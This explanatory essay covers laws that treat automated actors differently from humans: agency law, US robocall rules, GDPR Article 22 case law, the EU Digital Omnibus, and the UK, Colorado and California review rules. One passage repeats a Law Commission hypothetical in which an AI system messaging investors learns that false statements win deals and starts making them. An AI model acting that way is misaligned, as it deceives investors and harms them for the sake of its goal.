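# Existing laws that treat automated actors differently from humans

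## What it means for a law to treat machines and people differently

Some laws set one rule for a person who does something and another for a machine that does the same thing. In the United States, for example, a salesperson may dial a stranger's mobile number by hand and start pitching, as long as the number is not on the national Do Not Call Registry. If the same company uses an artificial voice to deliver the same pitch to the same number, it needs the stranger's consent beforehand. Registering a number should stop both live and recorded sales calls, according to the Federal Trade Commission's guide *Unwanted Calls*.

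Similar splits exist in the law on automated decisions, online shopping, share trading, driving and contracts. In each of these areas, an "automated actor" is a machine or program that does something the law would otherwise expect a person to do. The special rules for automated actors make sense only as exceptions to the ordinary position, in which a machine has no legal standing.

### The default: a machine is a tool

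Legal rules normally apply to persons, which in law include human beings, companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software cannot hold rights or owe obligations. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant or prosecutor has to find a person, human or corporate, who can be held responsible for it.

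Attribution is the legal step that treats what a machine did as the act of a particular person or company. It is usually so easy that no one notices it. When a firm sends an offer by fax, the offer is the firm's. More complex software need not change the result. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada, which was liable when its customer-service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer.

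Attribution also works between people. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, says the law sometimes treats one person's actions "as though they were done by another". Agency law is the main body of rules on when that happens. Its terms need some care because engineers now use the word "agent" for a kind of software.

### Principals, agents and authority

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from an influential summary of judge-made law, gives the standard American definition. The principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must consent. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first.

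Agency requires control. Deborah DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which a sponsor had given $8,000 to the operator of a website that published an allegedly defamatory message. The sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct because the sponsorship deal gave it no say over what the site published.

Authority determines which of the agent's acts bind the principal. An agent has actual authority for an act when he or she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. No set of instructions covers everything, so actual authority includes whatever the agent can reasonably understand the task to require. Lawyers call this implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to get a document delivered overnight, by 10 a.m., for at most $100. The agent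 may reasonably choose a courier at $95 over the postal service at $75. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the extra $50.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can also be bound by an act it never authorised, if the third party reasonably believed the agent had authority and that belief traces back to something the principal did. In one of DeMott's cases, a man ordered scrap railcars by e-mail, hauled them away and paid with a cheque for about $115,757 that bounced. The seller sued the company whose domain name appeared in the man's e-mail address, and lost. The court reasoned that if an address were enough, every employee "down to the night watchman" could commit a company to the same contracts as its president.

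An agent in the legal sense has to be a person, which rules out software. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, classes a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, calculator or fax machine. Riedl and Desai add that software does not agree to serve under a principal's control, as a human agent does. So an "AI agent", meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions in the world with little supervision, is generally not a legal agent. Neither is the "electronic agent" of American contract statutes, a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. The official commentary on one of those statutes describes it as a machine and a tool.

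The classification affects who pays for harm. An employer can escape liability for an employee who causes harm while on a "frolic" of their own. DeMott rejects that comparison for software, arguing that a user whose program malfunctions is in the same position as the user of any other faulty device, even if nobody foresaw the fault.

But the tool view can also leave an injured person worse off. An employer is often liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was not careless, which is called vicarious liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in 2026 that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person and so has no liability for anyone else to take on. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, claims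 will mostly have to be based on a contract or on the negligence of a human or company. Duties that a person cannot hand to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, are an exception. A hospital that used AI would probably be liable for a breach of that duty even if its decision to use the AI was not careless.

Scholars disagree about whether software must remain a tool in law. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that software cannot be a legal agent, but notes that the Restatement's commentary qualifies this with "at present". Kolt also lists scholars who reject that consensus, including Matthew Scherer, who argues that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions, as autonomous software does. Simon Chesterman replies that agency law stops helping when software is most autonomous,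 because a principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority.

Chesterman's objection seems more serious in practice. The human agent who overspent on the parcel could pay the $50. A program has no money, so calling it an agent could excuse the principal and leave nobody to pay.

### The four parts of a special rule

A special rule for automated actors changes this default in a defined situation. Four parts are enough to describe one:

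- the trigger, which is the fact about automation that makes the rule apply
- the duty, which is what somebody must then do or not do
- the bearer, who is the person that owes the duty, often the deployer (whoever puts the system to use) and sometimes the company that built it
- the remedy, which is what follows if the bearer fails

One trigger in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* is an artificial or prerecorded voice. Any person who makes a call using such a voice must have the called party's prior express consent. If the caller doesn't, the recipient can recover $500 per violation, or their actual loss if that is greater, and a court may triple the award if the caller acted willfully or knowingly.

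The same section of the Code also lets people sue over calls that break the do-not-call rules, whether a person or a machine is speaking, but on terms milder for callers. The recipient must have received more than one call from the same entity within twelve months, the fixed sum is "up to" $500, and a caller with reasonable procedures to prevent such calls has a defence. The provision on artificial voices contains no such defence, so using a machine affects the recipient's remedy as well as the caller's duty.

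The hardest part of these laws to draft is the trigger, the condition that determines when they apply. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, argue that nobody has a decent definition of a robot and that attempts to write one go wrong. They say California's legal definition of a "bot" is so broad that it might cover an ordinary smartphone, while American vehicle safety standards that presume a human driver could end up excluding automated systems even if they are the best drivers on the road. They would rather have laws "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning behaviour instead of kinds of thing. Followed strictly, this advice would eliminate most special rules for machines. But they accept that the law must sometimes distinguish robots from people, and would mostly leave courts to do so case by case.

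It also matters what triggers a rule. The telephone rule depends on the voice. When the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, it added that the rule applies even if a live agent on the line controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). Other rules depend on the absence of a person. A rule about solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about someone made without meaningful human involvement, stops applying once a deployer adds a reviewer with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Deployers therefore have a reason to add a reviewer, and courts have a reason to check whether that reviewer is meaningfully involved.

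The duties come in eight kinds, and a single law may combine several of them:

- prohibition: the machine may not do the thing at all
- consent: the machine may act only if the affected person agreed first
- disclosure: someone must tell people that they are dealing with a machine
- human review: a person must check the outcome, either beforehand or when somebody objects
- licence: the operator needs official permission before using the machine
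- technical limits: the system must have certain controls, such as a check that blocks or flags a trading order before it reaches the market (a pre-trade control) or a means of cancelling all outstanding orders at once (a kill function)
- records: someone must keep logs from which others can work out what happened
- shifted liability: a different person answers for the harm than would if a human had acted

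### Five reasons for singling out machines

The most familiar reason for treating machines differently is cost. A human caller can make only so many calls in a day, and somebody has to pay for the time. According to the FTC's consumer leaflet *Robocalls*, there are so many robocalls because the internet makes it "cheap and easy" for scammers to call from anywhere in the world. Conduct that people tolerate from one salesperson may be intolerable when a program can repeat it a million times. Riedl and Desai similarly worry that AI agents could let a malicious user run larger and more sophisticated disinformation campaigns.

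Speed is a separate problem, since even a single machine may do damage before anyone can step in. People who delegate work usually monitor it, but Kolt argues that monitoring may not be effective with AI agents that operate at superhuman speed or take actions their users would find surprising. Desai and Riedl point out that human agents also make mistakes in mundane commercial tasks, and that AI agents might make them more often and at greater cost.

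Most criminal offences and some civil claims require proof that the defendant knew or intended something, or was reckless. The Law Commission gives an example based on a British offence of knowingly or recklessly making false statements to induce someone into a financial agreement. In it, a company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements win more agreements and starts to make them. No employee reads the messages before they go out.

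The system cannot commit the offence, because it is not a person. Its act can be attributed to the company, but the company did not know about any particular false statement. Recklessness would require proof that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it, which could be hard to show if the risk had looked remote. Nobody may have committed a crime, although an employee who knowingly wrote the same messages could have. A rule that does not depend on anyone's state of mind avoids this problem.

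Riedl and Desai observe that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, but software cannot. Kolt extends the point to rewards and informal social sanctions, noting that it is unclear how any of them could be applied to an AI agent. The threat of a penalty leads many people to follow the rules even when no one is watching. If that threat does not affect a machine, the law has to put the pressure on a person instead, perhaps before the machine starts work.

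The remaining reason is dignity. A person who loses a job or a welfare payment because of a computer's output may object that no one considered their case, even if the output was accurate. A similar objection came up in State v Loomis, a Wisconsin case that the Law Commission discusses. The sentencing court had relied partly on COMPAS, a commercial tool that used a trade-secret method to estimate how likely an offender was to commit another crime. The offender argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence. He lost, partly because the score had not been the only factor. The Law Commission adds that people can ask a human official what he or she took into account, but may have no reliable way to find this out from an opaque system.

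### Laws on AI products

Many laws that apply to AI make no comparison with people. Under the product liability regime that European countries adopted from the 1980s, for example, producers are liable for harm caused by defective products, and a court need not consider how a person would have done the product's job. Much of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act similarly sets duties for different kinds of AI system. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can owe those duties regardless of what the law requires of a human recruiter.

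As a rough test, a law treats machines and people differently if replacing the machine with a person changes the rule that governs the same act. Under the American telephone statute, the do-not-call rules are the same for live and recorded callers, but the consent rule differs. Another provision regulates the equipment by forbidding calls from automatic dialling systems that do not meet federal technical standards.

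Product standards are sometimes hard to distinguish from rules that treat machines and people differently. A compulsory control on a trading program is the second kind if it would not apply to a human trader placing the same orders by hand, even though it resembles a product standard.

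## Decisions made solely by computer under EU data protection law

European data protection law usually entitles a loan applicant to have a person review a rejection made by a program, but not one made by a bank clerk. The difference comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the EU since May 2018. Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions. The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. The person the data describe is the "data subject".

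### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that French officials planned a project called SAFARI, which would link government files on individuals through a single identity number. After an outcry, the government appointed a commission on computing and liberty, whose work led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 1 required computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties.

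Article 2 applied the principle to decisions. No court could base an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing that produced a profile of the person. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for an assessment. The word "solely" in today's law goes back to this weaker rule. Article 3 gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

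The European Commission took up the idea in 1990, when it proposed a data protection directive, a type of EU law that each country carries out through its own legislation. The Commission argued that people should have a part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose it if an institution decides on the basis of their "data shadow" alone. In its amended proposal of 1992, the Commission added that human decision-makers may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and in effect stop deciding.

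The eventual rule addresses that second worry poorly, because it covers decisions in which no human takes a real part, not decisions by humans who defer to machines. Much of the later litigation is about this gap.

Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave everyone a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised. Under the contract exception, a company had to provide a safeguard, such as a chance for the customer to put his or her point of view, only if it refused the customer's request.

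The GDPR replaced the directive with a single text that applies directly in every member state. Its drafters added explicit consent as a third exception and made human intervention a minimum safeguard. They gave their reasons in recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. The recital adds accuracy and discrimination to the older concerns, stating that controllers should use sound statistical methods, correct errors and prevent discriminatory effects. Breaches can now lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

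### What Article 22 covers and allows

Article 22 applies to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects on the data subject or "similarly significantly" affects him or her. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. An authority that cancels a housing benefit or refuses someone citizenship has changed that person's legal position. Similarly significant effects are harder to identify. Recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators issued in 2018, most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, except in some cases, such as repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone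 in financial difficulty.

A decision is still "solely" automated if a person merely passes on the computer's result.

A controller may still make a solely automated decision on one of three grounds:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the data subject has given explicit consent

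The contract ground covers only necessary decisions, and regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly in their guidelines. A controller can't rely on this ground if it could achieve the same result effectively by less intrusive means. The regulators' example of a case that could qualify is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to discard the irrelevant ones. Consent is also difficult to rely on because it must be freely given, and a customer who must either accept the computer's decision or go without the service has little freedom.

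When a controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the data subject obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. Decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or religion, need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, with safeguards in both cases.

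Article 22 gives people a right to a process, but it does not guarantee a different result. A reviewer can reconsider a refusal and confirm it.

### A prohibition or a right to object

Under Article 22(1), the data subject "shall have the right not to be subject to" such a decision. Lawyers have long disagreed over whether this forbids controllers from making the decision or gives people a right to object that they must invoke.

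The directive had allowed either approach. Germany wrote its version as a ban on controllers making decisions solely by computer. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, an individual could send a company written notice not to make such decisions about him or her. Without such a notice, the company could generally go ahead, but it had to tell the individual afterwards that it had decided by computer.

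A prohibition requires the controller to have one of the three grounds before it uses the system, whereas a right to object would let it process everyone's applications automatically and deal only with those who complained. The difference matters a lot in practice because most people don't know when a computer has decided about them.

Luca Tosoni, a legal scholar, defended the second reading in a 2021 article. The wording of Article 22 supports this reading, as does its place in the GDPR's chapter on data subjects' rights, under a heading that begins with the right to object. The EU also adopted a sister law on policing at the same time that expressly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions, so the drafters could have written an explicit ban into the GDPR too.

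The regulators took the opposite view in their guidelines, reading the rule as a prohibition. Recital 71 describes when automated decisions "should be allowed", which would be an odd phrase if they were already lawful until someone objected. The exceptions also make more sense under a prohibition, since it's hard to see why a controller would need explicit consent for decisions it could already make about anyone who didn't object.

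In its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the regulators and described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. The Court has the final word on the meaning of EU law, so its judgment settles the question for the current text.

### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank's program gets her score from a credit agency, compares it with a cut-off and rejects her application within seconds, without any employee seeing it.

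The refusal is a solely automated decision, and the recital lists refusing credit online as an example of a significant effect, so the bank needs a legal ground for it. The bank will probably say that the decision was necessary for entering into a loan contract. That is doubtful on the regulators' reading of "necessary", because an employee could have assessed the application, perhaps by the next day. The bank would be safer if a national law authorised automated credit decisions, or if the applicant had explicitly consented and could have chosen a human assessment instead.

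Even if the bank has a valid ground, it must tell her when it collects her data that it makes automated decisions, and give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. If she asks, an employee must look at the refusal. She might explain that the agency has recorded a debt she paid off years ago. The employee could then overturn the decision, or check the record and refuse her again.

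If the bank has no valid ground, or ignores her request, she can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court, and can claim compensation for any damage she suffered.

If a clerk had assessed the application by hand, the applicant could still have asked for a copy of her data and had the old debt corrected, but she would have had no right under Article 22 to a second decision. A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, narrows this difference for loans. It gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness check *involves* automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid the duty by adding a clerk at the end.

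Adding a clerk matters under Article 22. If the bank had an employee sign each refusal, it could argue that its decisions were no longer solely automated. The credit agency could argue that it had only supplied a score and had decided nothing. If both arguments succeeded, the applicant would have no protection under Article 22, even though the score had effectively determined the result.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

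*SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) concerned a credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The agency calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt by comparing the person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

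OQ complained to the data protection regulator of the state of Hesse and sued the regulator when it declined to act. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

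The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender how the agency had calculated the score, and the lender generally wouldn't know. The agency would know, but the rules on automated decisions wouldn't require it to answer.

After *SCHUFA*, the company that runs the scoring system can have duties under Article 22 even when a separate lender issues the refusal. Having a clerk at the lender handle the application doesn't remove those duties if the clerk follows the score. The judgment thus addresses the Commission's 1992 concern that people would give a machine's output too much weight.

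The Court didn't define "draws strongly". The phrase covers a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it might not cover one that combines the score with income, savings and an interview. The agency can't easily tell how each lender uses its score. The same calculation could therefore count as a prohibited decision when one lender uses it but not when another does.

An agency also has difficulty finding a lawful ground. It usually has no contract with the people it scores and has not asked for their consent to a decision. It could argue that the lender's contract is enough, since Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller" without specifying which one. Otherwise it needs a law authorising the decision. Germany had a provision on credit scoring, but the Court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law and left the Wiesbaden court to examine it.

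### What the controller has to explain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was made. Article 15 of the GDPR, the general right of access to one's own data, therefore entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but the binding articles don't repeat the phrase.

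The Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as a poor risk. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to explain its assessment, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision too. The information the agency had supplied suggested that CK's credit standing was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

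The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to CK's personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the duty, because most people could not use either to check or contest the outcome. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The loan applicant above might learn, for instance, that she would have passed the cut-off without the old debt.

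An agency can't refuse to give an explanation merely by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR.

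The standard seems workable for a credit score built from a few dozen known factors. It will be harder to meet for a system whose developers cannot reliably say which inputs produced a result, and the judgment makes no exception for such systems.

### Enforcement in Austria and Hamburg

In 2025, one regulator applied these rules to a credit agency, and another applied them to a company that made the final decision.

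The Austrian case concerned KSV1870, a large credit agency. An electricity supplier had automatically rejected a would-be customer because of KSV1870's assessment. The Austrian data protection authority followed *SCHUFA*, treated the agency's scoring as a decision in its own right, and found that it breached Article 22. The authority thereby applied the reasoning outside lending, to an essential household service.

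Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit standing, and the company didn't give them adequate reasons when they asked why. The commissioner took the company's cooperation into account when setting the fine.

The Hamburg fine was for failing to explain decisions, so the case gives little guidance on when a lender may decide by computer. A company with a valid legal ground and a well-designed system can still break the law if its customer service staff can't explain what the system did.

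### The Digital Omnibus

While courts and regulators were extending Article 22, the European Commission proposed rewriting it. The rewrite is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission presented on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text.

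The Commission's version drops the phrase about a right. It allows a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to be "based solely on automated processing" only on one of the three existing grounds. It also changes the contract ground, which would apply even if someone could have made the decision by other means. The Commission's stated aim was legal certainty.

EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's rewrite moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection has some force as to emphasis, since a text that opens with permission invites a more generous reading. But a rule that allows solely automated decisions *only* on listed grounds still forbids them on any other, and the ban would apply without anyone having to invoke it. The Commission's wording is arguably clearer on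 that point than the current text.

The change to the contract ground matters more. At present our applicant can argue that the bank didn't need a solely automated decision because an employee could have assessed her. The Commission's text would remove that argument. The bank would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, but almost any lender has to assess applicants before lending, so this test would rule out few automated decisions on ordinary credit.

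The Council's drafts restored the structure of Article 22 and kept much of the substance. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to that structure from the Council's first draft in February. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note to governments, explains that the revised text preserves the prohibition with limited exemptions and the "rights-based nature" of the provision. The Council's presidency, which rotates among member states and drafts the compromises, wrote the note.

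The May version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the Commission's point about contracts in recital 38. The recital states that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to reach it, and that the possibility of a human deciding "does not prevent the controller" from leaving the decision entirely to a machine. The article again gives the data subject a right not to be subject to such decisions, followed by the three grounds that permit them. It also keeps the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision.

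It matters whether the point is in a recital or an article, because recitals can influence how courts read a law but don't bind as its articles do. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council for moving much of what remained of the Commission's data protection reforms into recitals. A recital would leave the loan applicant some room to argue that "necessary" still means necessary, but the bank would have the stronger argument because the recital addresses her exact objection.

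The wording then stayed stable for a while. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note of 11 June, lists no changes to recital 38 or to the amendment of Article 22, and the fifth draft from the Council of the EU (2026) later that month keeps both in substance. The fifth draft would also excuse some small, low-risk businesses, such as a craftsman dealing directly with clients, from giving customers information they already have, unless the business makes automated decisions under Article 22.

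Governments were due to agree their position at the end of June. The item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT. Governments reached agreement on 21 October, the day the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

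This negotiating mandate may not have kept the June wording on Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the mandate's provisions on the definition of personal data, sensitive data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention automated decisions. That may mean governments left the June compromise alone, but they reopened at least one other part of the package. In June the presidency was still rejecting a separate GDPR article on using personal data to develop AI, and the October mandate contains one, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

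The Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, which largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft report is a starting point for amendments, and in early October Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart. Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin.

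The 2016 text, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in *SCHUFA*, remains in force across the EU until the two institutions agree. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with a more permissive rule.

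## Laws that require a human to review automated decisions, and whether review works

In Britain, a bank can now use a computer to reject a loan applicant without meeting any of the three grounds that the EU's Article 22 allows for such decisions. It must instead provide safeguards, including human review of the refusal if the applicant asks for it. Related rules take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. All of these laws rest on the assumption that a human reviewer will catch at least some of the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption, and the results are discouraging in many settings and better in a few.

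### Britain's permission with safeguards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The new articles still concern decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but they define a "solely" automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

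For most decisions of this kind, Article 22C requires only safeguards. The controller must tell people about the decisions it has taken and, as in the EU, let them be heard, contest the result and have a human step in. It still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using personal data, but legitimate business interests may be enough. The loan applicant can't object, as she could in the EU, that an employee could have assessed her instead.

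Article 22B still bans solely automated significant decisions that rely even partly on special category data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, with two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The second applies if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. The rules have therefore changed little for a life insurer whose program reads medical records.

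The range of decisions these rules cover can also change without a new Act. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular kind of human involvement is or is not meaningful.

The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no *opportunity* for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision. On that wording, a decision would fall outside the rule if an officer could have stepped in, even if none did.

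### What the British regulator expects of a reviewer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
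- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should check every decision. Spot checks don't meet the requirement, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement.

In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. In another example, a bank's software sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history, and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO counts this as a solely automated decision because the review comes after the bank has applied the result.

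The guidance also excludes some systems that only apply a rule set by a human. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the shop has made the decision, even though a machine rejects the other cards.

The ICO's consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the guidance was still marked as a draft in June. Courts could read the statute differently from the ICO, since its guidance doesn't bind them.

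### Colorado's wider trigger

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect with Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature dropped requirements including compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. The new law consists mostly of notices and rights for people who receive an unfavourable decision.

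The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home, a loan or a school place, even if the system doesn't make the decision alone. The output must be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

A deployer must give notice that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". That last requirement addresses deference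 to machines more directly than anything in the British articles.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the deployer sixty days to fix it.

Adding a human reviewer can take a deployer outside the law in Europe, but not in Colorado. Draft rules from the Colorado Attorney General (2026) give the example of an employer that uses software to recommend people for promotion and has two human reviewers check each recommendation. The employer must still send an explanation to an employee who isn't promoted.

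In Colorado, whether an automated output materially influences a decision depends partly on the meaning of "de minimis". The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions in August. Under the first, only an output with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact would be de minimis. Under the second, an output could be de minimis if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. Both versions would presume material influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision matches it, but the deployer could rebut this presumption with evidence.

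The interim draft of 6 October adopted the second version and kept the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation. It applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same answer as the software on independent grounds, so employers have less reason to pay for a reviewer.

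The objection is partly right, since an accurate reviewer would usually agree with accurate software. But an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewer judged the case independently or simply approved the software's output. The deployer holds the records that could show which, so requiring it to produce them seems reasonable. Consumer groups led by the privacy organisation EPIC pressed for stronger rules at the hearing on 26 October. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

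### California's narrower one

California's regulations, issued under its consumer privacy act, apply only to businesses above certain size or data-use thresholds. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business bases a significant decision on the output without genuine human involvement. Involvement is genuine only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

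A business covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the system and, on request, explain how the system handled their data. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Exceptions include one for some hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job, without unlawful discrimination.

| | Britain | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No meaningful human involvement | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
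| Can a genuine reviewer take the decision outside the rule? | Yes | Only if the output played a minor part | Yes |
| Human review after a bad outcome | On request | On request, if commercially reasonable | Appeal or opt-out, with exceptions |

Suppose a recruiter sees a program's ranking of 200 applicants, reads the CV of the woman in 140th place and rejects her. If the recruiter really considered the CV, Britain and California apply only ordinary law to the rejection. Colorado presumes that the ranking influenced the decision unless the employer shows otherwise.

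The trade group CCIA (2026) complained in July that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's. The October draft narrows the gap, because the evidence that would rebut the presumption (independent review of other information, understanding of the subject, authority to decide) is close to California's three-part test. If the final rules keep this provision, Colorado deployers will again have an incentive to add a reviewer, and someone will have to judge whether the review was real.

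### The xAI lawsuit and federal pressure

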